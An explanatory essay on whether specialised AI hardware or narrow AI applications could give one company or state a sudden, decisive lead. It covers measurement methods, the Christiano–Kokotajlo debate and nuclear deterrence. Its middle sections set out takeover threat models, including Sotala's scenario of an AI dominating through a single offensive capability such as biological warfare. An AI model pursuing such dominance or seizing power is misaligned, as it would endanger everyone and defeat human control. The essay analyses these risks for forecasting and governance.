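# Can specialised hardware or narrow AI applications give one actor a sudden lead while AI progresses smoothly?

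## What a sudden lead is and how to measure one

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved along fairly regular trends. Each year the best systems score higher on tests of general ability, and a dollar buys more of the computing power they run on. These trends describe the field as a whole, so they don't show whether one company or country could quickly pull well ahead of the others while overall progress stays smooth.

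One possible source of such a lead is specialised hardware, meaning a chip that does AI calculations much faster or more cheaply than anything rivals have. Another is a narrow application, meaning an AI system built for one kind of task, or a general system used for one, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or finding flaws in software. Either could matter for commerce, military power, and how much warning governments and competitors get. How much it would matter depends on the size of the lead and how long it lasts, and neither has an obvious unit.

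Progress is smooth when it stays close to an extrapolation of the past trend. A discontinuity is a jump above that trend, measured in the years of earlier progress it equals. A lead is the gap between one actor and its rivals at a given time, and it can be measured in two ways. The performance ratio is how many times better the leader does than the best rival on a stated metric. The clock-time lead is how long the nearest rival will need to reach the leader's current level. A lead is sudden when the gap opens much faster than the competitors' earlier record would suggest.

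### A jump by the field, a lead by one actor, and dominance

A jump by the whole field would appear as a break in some broad measure of ability, such as the research organisation Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the highest score on this index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models that month, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without that feature had gained 6 points a year, so the slope changed once, but progress on the index has been close to smooth since then.

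One company can take a lead on such an index without changing the overall trend much. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). At 14 points a year, a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. The score was above what the earlier trend predicted, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

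Much larger leads than this can coexist with a smooth overall curve, for two reasons. The first is that averaging can hide a large gain on one task. Suppose an index takes the geometric mean of performance on fifty tasks, and one company becomes a hundred times better at one of them. The index rises by about 10%, which is less than three months of progress if the trend is 50% growth a year. Someone watching only the index would notice nothing unusual, even though the company had a hundredfold advantage at that task.

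The other reason is that a graph of the best result to date doesn't show how far behind the followers are. If the leader keeps improving on schedule while its nearest rival loses access to advanced chips for two years, the record stays on trend but the gap grows to two years or more. A discontinuity can also occur without giving anyone a lead, for example if a researcher publishes a method that makes every system ten times better and every company adopts it within the week.

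The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A high performance ratio on one metric falls far short of this. A firm whose chips compute ten times more cheaply than anyone else's still needs factories to make them and electricity to run them. It also needs to use the extra computing in a way that its rivals cannot match or block by other means.

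### Measuring a jump against the past

The most developed method for measuring discontinuities comes from AI Impacts (2019), a research group that searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. For each metric, such as the size of the largest ship, the group records the best value known at each date and calculates how fast the metric was improving before a new record. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the new record would have taken at the old rate, minus the years that actually passed since the last record.

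Suppose a metric stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later it reaches 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress and large if it equals at least a hundred, so this one is substantial and just short of large.

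Because of the subtraction, a long stall followed by a sudden catch-up does not count, though it might look very sudden to people alive at the time. If the same metric had stayed at 600 for a century and then jumped to 800, the calculation would give 100 minus 100, or zero, because the metric would have ended up where an observer a century earlier would have expected it.

The measured size of a jump depends heavily on the choice of past trend. The researchers at AI Impacts chose the trend by judgement, decided case by case whether a line or an exponential fitted better, and revised the choice as new data came in. They computed the rate of progress from only the first and last points of the chosen stretch. When data are sparse or noisy, a new point can land far above the best-guess trend without being very surprising, because nobody had good reason to trust the trend. They therefore labelled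 a jump "robust" only if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established pattern.

### Turning a ratio into years

Computing hardware improves by a roughly constant percentage each year and not by a constant amount, so the conversion needs logarithms. If a metric grows by a fraction g a year, then after t years it has multiplied by (1 + g) to the power t. Setting this equal to the performance ratio R and solving for t gives

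lead in years = ln(R) / ln(1 + g)

The formula needs a growth rate. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the computing a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% for the growth rate. The estimate covers 24 chips, weights each by how much buyers spent on it, and adjusts for inflation. For computing per watt, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found growth of 40% a year, a doubling about every two years. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of about 29%. The 40% figure is the better one to use because it matches the doubling time in the original analysis.

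| Performance ratio | Years at 49% a year (per dollar) | Years at 40% a year (per watt) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 13.7 |

A chip that is 50% better than its best rival is about a year ahead. Lead time grows with the logarithm of the performance ratio, so going from tenfold to a hundredfold adds only as much time as going from parity to tenfold. The same ratio is also a shorter lead in a field that improves faster. A tenfold ratio equals 116 years of progress in a field that improves by 2% a year, but less than six years for AI chips. To reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, a single new chip would have to multiply performance per dollar about 54 times. A chip can therefore be a great commercial success without counting as a discontinuity.

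These figures are approximate. Across the confidence interval for growth in performance per dollar, a tenfold ratio equals 4.5 to 7.5 years. Growth was also uneven. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. A 1.5-fold lead would equal seven years at the slower rate but seven months at the faster one. The average over the whole period is a safer guide, but it combines two very different growth rates and covers only three years.

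A more basic limit is that the formula gives the clock-time lead only if the rival improves at the trend rate. A rival that can copy the leader's idea may need much less time. It currently takes about 18 months to design a chip and send the finished plan to the factory, and production adds more time, so a rival that copies might close a tenfold lead, worth almost six years of ordinary progress, in two or three years. A rival that export controls have cut off from the best factories might improve at only 20% a year, and would then need more than twelve years to close the same gap.

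The leader may also lose its lead by selling the advance to others. The exclusivity period is the time during which only one actor can use an advance, and it is close to zero for a chip sold on the open market. Nvidia can be years ahead of other chip designers without giving any of its customers a lead over the others. Google and Amazon, by contrast, have built their AI chips mainly to use in their own data centres and to rent out, although Google and its manufacturing partner Broadcom have recently begun to sell Google's chips outright.

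### What the chips do

An accelerator is a chip built to run AI calculations faster or more cheaply than a general-purpose processor can. Most of those calculations are multiplications and additions on large grids of numbers, and an accelerator does many of them at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which designers first developed to draw images and later adapted to AI. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed from the start for one task or family of tasks. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is an ASIC for AI. Specialisation lets designers leave out circuits that the task does not need, but it makes the chip less useful, or useless, for anything else.

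Accelerators are used mainly for training and inference. Training builds a model from data by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs improve, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Inference runs the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A chip may be excellent at inference and poor at training, so a lead in one does not necessarily carry over to the other.

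Inference performance also has two measures, throughput and latency. Throughput is the total work done per unit of time, usually counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Latency is the delay before one result comes back. There is a trade-off between them because a chip works most efficiently when it handles many users' requests together, but each user then waits longer. The trade-off was strong in a test of the Vera Rubin NVL72, one of Nvidia's newest systems, which the benchmarking consortium MLCommons published in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that the system produced 48,929 tokens a second when serving 1,536 requests at once. Each user got about 32 tokens a second, and for one request in ten the first token took more than nine seconds to arrive. With only five requests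 at once, total output fell to 804 tokens a second, but each user got 161 and nearly all of them received a first token within a fifth of a second.

The same type of machine was thus sixty times more productive in one setting and five times faster for each user in the other. A competitor could beat it by a wide margin on one measure and lose on the other, and both companies could truthfully claim a record.

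### Why the choice of metric changes the answer

Chips are usually measured by their peak speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which is the theoretical maximum given on the specification sheet. Well-optimised training typically uses 35 to 50% of that peak, and less careful work uses as little as 10 to 20%. A chip with twice another's peak speed is therefore no faster in practice if it runs at half the utilisation.

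Memory is a large part of the reason. A chip can only multiply numbers that have reached it, and memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older analysis, found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, doubled every 4.1 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about twentyfold in a decade and bandwidth about fivefold, so a growing share of the arithmetic units may sit idle waiting for data.

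The amount of work in one operation also varies. Chips can store numbers with more or fewer binary digits, and as a rough rule, halving the digits doubles the number of operations per second. A maker can therefore double its headline figure by quoting 4-bit arithmetic where a rival quotes 8-bit. Epoch AI corrects for this in its per-dollar estimate by multiplying operations by the number of bits in each. This correction does not help when designs differ more deeply. On some accelerators, a single operation does what a GPU would need several to do. Some also keep all their memory on the chip, so their external memory bandwidth would be listed as zero.

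Measuring useful work directly can give a very different answer from counting operations per second. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026), produced for Epoch AI, compares chips by their modelled inference capacity, taking memory and the links between chips into account. Nexithon Technologies reports that, by this measure, Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of the older H100 on agentic work, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools to complete a task. The GB300 performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Some of the difference comes from how the chips are linked, since GB300 chips in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300 chips in groups of eight, although both use the same silicon.

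To convert a ratio into years, the ratio and the growth rate have to refer to the same metric. Epoch AI estimates that raw performance per chip grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a ratio of 2.5 equals two years and a ratio of 25 almost seven, but the second figure is wrong because the 25 is a gain in inference and the 1.6 is a trend in arithmetic. Inference capacity has been growing faster. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) compares that growth with 2.6 times for computing capacity. Both figures cover all the chips in the estimate, so they include growth in the number of chips. At the faster rate for inference, a 25-fold ratio would equal fewer years. For new metrics, there is often no record long enough to give a growth rate.

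The size of a lead also depends on whether it is measured per chip or per unit of power. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reproduces a count of simultaneous AI agents in which the GB300 runs about 41 times as many as Nvidia's older H200 per chip, but 24 times as many per megawatt, because the newer chip also draws more power. Which ratio matters depends on what is scarce. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, made agents per megawatt the main metric of its own benchmark because the supply of power increasingly limits AI capacity. It counts only agents that get their answers within set limits on speed and delay.

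Dividing by price shrinks leads too. A chip three times as fast as its rival, at three times the price, has no lead for a buyer who can order more of the slower one. Epoch AI finds that the GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, but only about 37 times as much per dollar. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times the computing per dollar of the GB300, a lead of about 2.3 years on the trend. However, Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made, and Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. The advantage is real for Google as a user of computing, but it is much weaker evidence that Google's engineers are two years ahead of Nvidia's.

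A company can have the best chip and still have less total computing power than a rival. If it could make only 10,000 chips, each ten times better than the standard one, it would have a tenth of the computing power of a rival with a million standard chips. The industry is normally close to this situation, since one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all advanced AI chips and demand exceeds supply. By late 2025 Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI, even though some custom ASICs performed better per dollar.

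An actor can also gain a lead by adding computing capacity, without better chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. At those rates, OpenAI's share of the total rises by about a third each year. Competitors can usually anticipate this kind of lead because it requires spending on data centres, which take years to build.

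Because no single number is reliable across all these metrics, some researchers in AI hardware and governance proposed in 2026 to model each type of architecture separately instead of plotting one trend for all chips. For each type, they would record what currently limits it at three levels: the chip's design, the processes for designing and manufacturing it, and how operators deploy it. The main limit on GPUs is low utilisation. Designs that keep their memory on the chip are limited by the size and cost of that memory, and a large model needs a great many such chips. Chips as large as a whole silicon wafer depend on a special manufacturing process at TSMC. A forecaster could then ask what would happen to one architecture if its particular limit were removed. A jump by a single actor might well begin this way, and an industry-wide average would show it late or not at all.

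The proposal is at an early stage, and its detailed method is still to come. It also makes it harder to measure how far ahead a new design is. A new architecture has no past trend of its own, so AI Impacts' measure does not apply to its first chip, and separate trends for separate designs provide no way to compare one design with another. That comparison still requires a measure that all designs share, such as the cost of finishing a fixed set of tasks at a fixed quality and within a fixed delay.

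## The argument over whether smooth progress prevents a large lead

A large lead is arithmetically possible even if the overall trend is smooth, but researchers disagree about how likely it is. Some think the forces that keep progress smooth also keep rivals close together. Others think one project could still get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. They have mostly debated this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task at least as well as a person, and for "takeoff", the period in which AI would go from roughly that level to far beyond it. Most of the arguments apply just as well to a chip or a narrow application.

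### Why rivals might stay close behind

In his essay *Takeoff Speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case that smooth progress prevents a large lead. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay passage by passage. Christiano argues that someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one, and that the slightly worse system would already bring almost as much economic growth and military strength. The owner of the best system would therefore face rivals whose systems were nearly as good, in a world that earlier systems had already changed. Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

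Investment is one reason to expect this pattern. When people care about a result, they try every affordable way to improve it, so they usually find partial solutions first. A new approach tends to start worse than the old one, improve faster and gradually overtake it, as cars did with horses. Christiano's rough guess is that big jumps account for about 10% of algorithmic progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale.

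Trade also narrows the gaps between projects. A company that sells its invention earns money to develop the next one. If it keeps the invention to itself, it depends on investors' money, which in a fast-growing economy would soon be small compared with its rivals' earnings. Selling exposes an invention to copying, but companies that don't sell also lose secrets through leaks, spies and departing employees. If one project still pulls ahead, the others can pool their work and deny the leader access to it. Christiano adds that a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would need a large share of the world's spending, which would make it more like a coalition of states than a company.

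Christiano allows some exceptions, such as a technology whose fixed cost is a significant part of a country's output and which has no cheaper, worse version. Whoever pays for it gets the whole benefit at once. He thinks such cases are uncommon. In a comment that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo quoted in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Christiano also agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily. He expects this to take less and less time as progress accelerates. A state can tax its whole economy to pay for a secret project, so it does not have to sell its inventions to avoid running out of money.

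### When a small technical gap has a large effect

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and Christiano's opponent in the 2021 exchange, objects that an almost finished technology may have much less effect than the finished one. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not just slower versions of their aeroplane. The first nuclear reactor was just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction an hour before it achieved one. In Yudkowsky's view, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added little to existing AI methods, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. An actor that crosses such a threshold first can do something its rivals cannot do at all, even if they are only months behind in technique.

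Thresholds can also make a lead worthless. Yudkowsky points out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy causes the rest of the delay before anyone receives it. A tool that did the design in an hour would have a performance ratio of 24, but vaccines would arrive hardly any sooner.

AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, answers the threshold argument on economic grounds. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and would charge accordingly, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this account, since their explosive power per kilogram was far above the earlier trend but their cost-effectiveness was not clearly above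 it.

This is a good reason to expect smooth progress in value for money, but a weaker one to expect small leads. If only one state has a weapon, it has an advantage over its enemies whatever the weapon cost. The reply also depends on many people seeing the threshold coming and investing to reach it. If only one company believes the threshold exists, the others will not have been investing to reach it.

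### Kokotajlo's argument for a large lead

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted smooth progress and argued that one project might be able to dominate anyway. He started from a slogan of Christiano's, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. The argument has five steps:

1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier.
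2. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years will be worth as much as 30 years was then.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today.
4. Leaks, spying and the pressure to sell will not speed up by the same factor, so a project could keep such a lead for the few years that matter.
5. A single project could therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage without any break in the trend. Kokotajlo put the chance at 30% or more.

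For the first step, Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo rating from chess, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He also noted that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. He acknowledged that these are armchair estimates. A German army sent back to 1910 would soon have run out of fuel, because industry then could not have supplied it. Superior weapons also do not guarantee political victory, as the United States found in Afghanistan.

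The fourth step has some historical support. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to make its own. DeepMind's parent company also kept funding it, even though it was then losing about a billion dollars a year. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thinks a whole economy leaks far more than a single project.

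He also answered a common objection, that a project could get ahead of the world only by inventing faster than everyone else combined. He replied that the leader can use all the public ideas as well as its own secret ones, so it only needs more secret ideas than any other single project has.

The possibility that rivals could form a coalition against the leader is harder to dismiss. Kokotajlo argued that they would struggle to pool AI research, because it depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He also argued that a coalition large enough to matter would leak its secrets to the leader. Christiano thinks progress depends more on computing power, energy and data. If so, the rest of the world could counterbalance a leader through ordinary trade, without unusual secrecy.

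### How faster progress shrinks a lead

Some months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo found a mistake in its fourth step and withdrew his support for it. In the *Review* he explained that he had confused the number of ideas that only the leader has with the leader's lead in clock time. If rivals discover 10 ideas a year, 30 exclusive ideas give the leader a three-year lead. If everyone's pace rises to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months. The clock-time lead therefore shrinks as everyone speeds up, even if nobody steals the leader's ideas.

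The leader can avoid this only by adding to its hoard as fast as general progress speeds up. Kokotajlo compared two projects that keep everything secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks sharply.

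He gave no figures for the cases in between, but his model implies them. It assumes that a project discovers ideas in proportion to those it can already use. Suppose that a constant share *s* of the leader's new ideas comes from its own secret work, and that the leader and its rival benefit equally from public research. By the time progress is ten times faster, the gap between them, counted in ideas, will have grown by a factor of 10 to the power *s*. Starting from a 30-idea gap and a pace of 10 ideas a year, the results are:

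| Share of the leader's progress from its own secret work | Gap in ideas at the faster pace | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 3 years |
| 50% | 95 | 11 months |
| 30% | 60 | 7 months |
| 10% | 38 | under 5 months |

Kokotajlo still thought a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. In the model, that share doubles the gap in ideas but cuts the clock-time lead by four-fifths. To do much better, the leader would need a source of progress its rivals could not share, such as an AI that speeds up its own research or a chip that only it can use.

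Secrets may become easier to keep relative to the pace of progress, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which will probably not speed up as much as the technology. Kokotajlo thinks this makes dominance more likely than in earlier accelerations, but he does not know whether it is enough to offset the automatic shrinking of leads.

### Whether the lead needed for dominance shrinks too

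A reader of the *Review* asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. If so, the lead needed in years would shrink at the same rate as the leader's actual lead, and the 30 ideas might still be enough. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky".

The reply holds if dominance requires a lead of a fixed number of ideas. Suppose that number is 300. This is a 30-year lead at 10 ideas a year and a three-year lead at 100 ideas a year. A project with 30 ideas has a tenth of what it needs at either pace, so faster progress has not weakened its position.

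But faster progress has not strengthened it either. The 30 ideas are enough in the fast world only if they would have been enough in the slow one, where they amounted to a three-year lead. Kokotajlo's original argument required more, because it relied on leads of ordinary length becoming decisive as the world sped up. To stay three years ahead through the acceleration, the leader has to expand the hoard from 30 ideas to 300. Kokotajlo recognised that this is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been during the twentieth century.

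Even the limited version of the reply works only if the leader's advantage depends on how many secret ideas it has. If the advantage depends instead on the ratio of secret ideas to shared ones, a fixed number of secret ideas is worth less as the shared stock grows. Thirty secret ideas on top of 100 shared ones are a 30% advantage, but on top of 1,000 they are only 3%. The leader also needs time to use its ideas. Four months may be enough to copy software onto more machines or to break into a network, but not to build a chip factory or a fleet. Kokotajlo had no data showing whether the lead needed for dominance had fallen as the pace of invention rose, though he said such data would help.

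The model also treats all ideas as equally useful. Another reader distinguished a broad advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one, which is overwhelming in a single important capability. Very few secret ideas, if they were the right ones, could give an actor a tall advantage through a narrow application.

### Arguments for a jump near human-level AI

AI Impacts reviewed the main arguments for expecting a discontinuity around the arrival of AGI. It found none convincing, given how rare large discontinuities have been in other technologies, but considered the question open. Three of the arguments bear directly on narrow leads.

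The argument from uneven skills is that a machine can take over a job only when it is good enough at every part of it, and by then its strongest skill may be far better than any human's. A self-driving car that is safe enough for the road might be vastly better than people at noticing bicycles, so cyclists' safety could improve abruptly when such cars became common. AI Impacts replies that the same effect should occur whenever one kind of process replaces another, and since replacements are common and large discontinuities are rare, the effect must usually be small. People can also use a machine's strong skills before it can do the whole job, as drivers do with satellite navigation.

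AI Impacts concedes that this last point does not cover every skill. A computer that reacts very fast but cannot drive safely can't make a human driver react faster. Its speed improves driving only once it gains the last skill it needs, and the improvement then comes all at once. Of the three arguments, this one leaves the most room for a sudden narrow lead, because machines are much faster than people and their speed is hard to combine with human skills.

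A technology "starts high" when its first version already scores well on a new measure. The first roller coaster, for example, raised the greatest joy ever caused by a roller coaster from zero to a considerable level. A new kind of AI might also start high on some measure that nobody had tracked before. The counterargument is that any measure that matters is part of a broader one with a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. If the new technology were as important as its first score made it seem, the broader measure would jump too.

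Deployment scaling is the idea that once someone has built one advanced AI, making many copies costs little, so the amount of machine intelligence in the world could rise sharply within days. AI Impacts answers that all software is cheap to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can amplify a jump that has already happened, but it is hard to see how it could cause one. It can still enlarge a lead, especially in software, because a company can run a better program on every suitable machine it owns almost at once but has to manufacture each copy of a better chip.

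### Dominance through a single capability

AI Impacts suggests that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. Kaj Sotala disagrees in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*. He thinks a hard takeoff, in which an AI becomes vastly superhuman at everything in a short time, would be enough for dominance but is not necessary. In his view, an attacker needs only one offensive capability that overwhelms the matching defence, plus enough ordinary competence to manage afterwards. His example is an AI that excels at biological warfare and is adequate at logistics and production.

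The lead in the crucial skill might not have to be large, because attacking can be easier than defending. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once, and that attackers usually adopt new technology first. Schneier adds that society still mostly wins, since attackers rarely do enough damage to bring down the whole system. Sotala's route therefore depends on AI making attacks much more destructive than they have been.

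Sotala identifies further requirements for this route. An attacker that depends on its victims' power stations and factories must be able to replace them, so a purely offensive lead is not enough. It also needs a weapon that spares its own side. States have generally avoided engineered pandemics because the disease could spread to their own people. An AI without a body would not face that risk, but a government or company using an AI would. Sotala's argument about an AI seizing power for itself is therefore weaker when applied to human actors.

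### Whether a lead in AI would overcome countermeasures

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an AI project would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it improved military capability extremely fast or in a single leap, and also defeated nuclear deterrence. If the improvement were gradual, other states could keep up with projects of their own or intervene before the leader finished.

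Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive. If AI advances through numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A decisive lead would therefore have to span many levels, and followers have several ways to prevent one. They can train their own models on the leader's outputs (distillation) or steal the leader's model. The paper reports that AI companies generally score two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, on which only the top level reliably stops the best-resourced states. As a last resort, a rival could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

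They do not regard any of these points as conclusive, since AI may also improve cybersecurity, and better algorithms might let a leader advance without the diminishing returns of adding computing power. Theft is also less of a threat to a lead in hardware, because a thief with a stolen chip design still needs a factory that can make it, whereas a stolen model runs on any suitable computer.

### Whether a lead in AI would overcome nuclear deterrence

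*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which the leader in AI could turn its advantage into lasting global control, even over nuclear-armed rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries in most matters but leave nuclear deterrence in place, from a "strategic monopoly", which would remove deterrence as well. Only a strategic monopoly clearly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage.

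The political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to bring about the second. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he points to North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. To change this, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against them.

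A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation on the real target. Fearon does not see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and choose its movements at random. A missile shield would face similar problems, and an enemy could bypass it by smuggling bombs in or sending them by sea.

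Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace take a similar view in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. One surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so finding most of a rival's submarines is not enough. Many countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI, such as stretching netting over roads to hide mobile launchers. The US Navy did have temporary advantages from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, but it was never good enough for a disarming strike. Lalwani and Winter-Levy are much less sure that their view holds in a very fast takeoff, when a rival might have no time to respond.

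The importance of confidence shows up in a simple formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Let π be the chance that a first strike succeeds, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I a fixed cost of the attempt. Striking first becomes worthwhile when the prize is worth at least

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is negligible, the prize must be worth 900 when the chance of success is 10%, but only about 11 when the chance is 90%. AI could therefore greatly weaken deterrence if it made leaders confident of success, though Fearon's point about untestable plans is a reason to doubt that it would. The same paper assumes that the winner of the race to AGI dominates completely and that the loser cannot retaliate, so its conclusions about that race are not evidence that a lead would bring dominance.

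Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a more detailed case for the opposite view. He thinks disarming strikes have been impossible because of cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defence cannot keep up. AI that automates engineering could reverse this ratio for the leading country alone, and Pimpale expects it to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

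Pimpale's figures support a weaker conclusion than his. In his example the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000, but the tenfold drop he forecasts would only make it as cheap as the missile. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up between half and 70% of spending. Eliminating both would cut total costs by a factor of two or three, so a tenfold cut would also require large savings in manufacturing and materials. Pimpale argues that automation would make components cheaper, and cheaper interceptors would help the leader even if they didn't become cheaper than missiles. But a disarming strike would need several large programmes to succeed together, so it is a poor example of what a lead in one narrow application could achieve.

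The more serious problem with relying on countermeasures is how long they take. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building the first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. The paper concludes that deterrence would survive in some scenarios and fail in others, because AI might reveal weaknesses faster than a state could rebuild its forces. Netting and decoys take much less time to produce than submarines, so the outcome depends partly on which countermeasures are needed.

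Even a lead that is not decisive could cause a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a nuclear-armed state might risk war to stop a rival whose AI seemed to be improving itself very rapidly. Its leaders would be acting on their beliefs about the rival's progress, which could be wrong.

A narrow lead can be valuable even if it does not overturn deterrence. Fearon expects the first users of AI on the battlefield to gain an edge against states without nuclear weapons, or in disputes over territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon adds that AI's largest military effect may come from making weapons factories more efficient, which depends on political and industrial organisation as well as on the AI.

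### What the argument leaves to evidence

These arguments are not enough to predict how large a lead a particular chip or application will give. Christiano predicts that a slightly worse version will usually exist when the best one appears, so the first question is how far each advance was ahead of its nearest competitor on a measure that matters to users. Under Kokotajlo's model, it matters more how long the advance stayed exclusive and whether its owner was adding to the lead faster than public research was eroding it.

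The disputes over thresholds and deterrence depend on whether the owner of a lead in one task can use it to gain money, computing power, faster research or military strength before the exclusivity period ends. A lead that can be used this way is more serious. A company that is a hundred times better at one task for six months may gain almost nothing outside it, while one with a modest advantage in designing chips or doing research might build on it for years.

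## What past technologies show about sudden jumps

Much of the case against sudden leads depends on the claim that technologies rarely jump. The most systematic test of that claim is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020). AI Impacts gathered suspected jumps from its researchers' own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each one, it chose metrics with usable historical data, such as the pounds of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and compared new records with the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans and syphilis deaths.

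The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years' worth of progress, spread over 20 of the trends. Most were in trends so noisy or sparse that the researchers did not find them very surprising. Only 14 were both large (at least a hundred years' worth) and robust (a clear break from an established pattern). Those 14 came from ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, Germany's long-range Paris Gun, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

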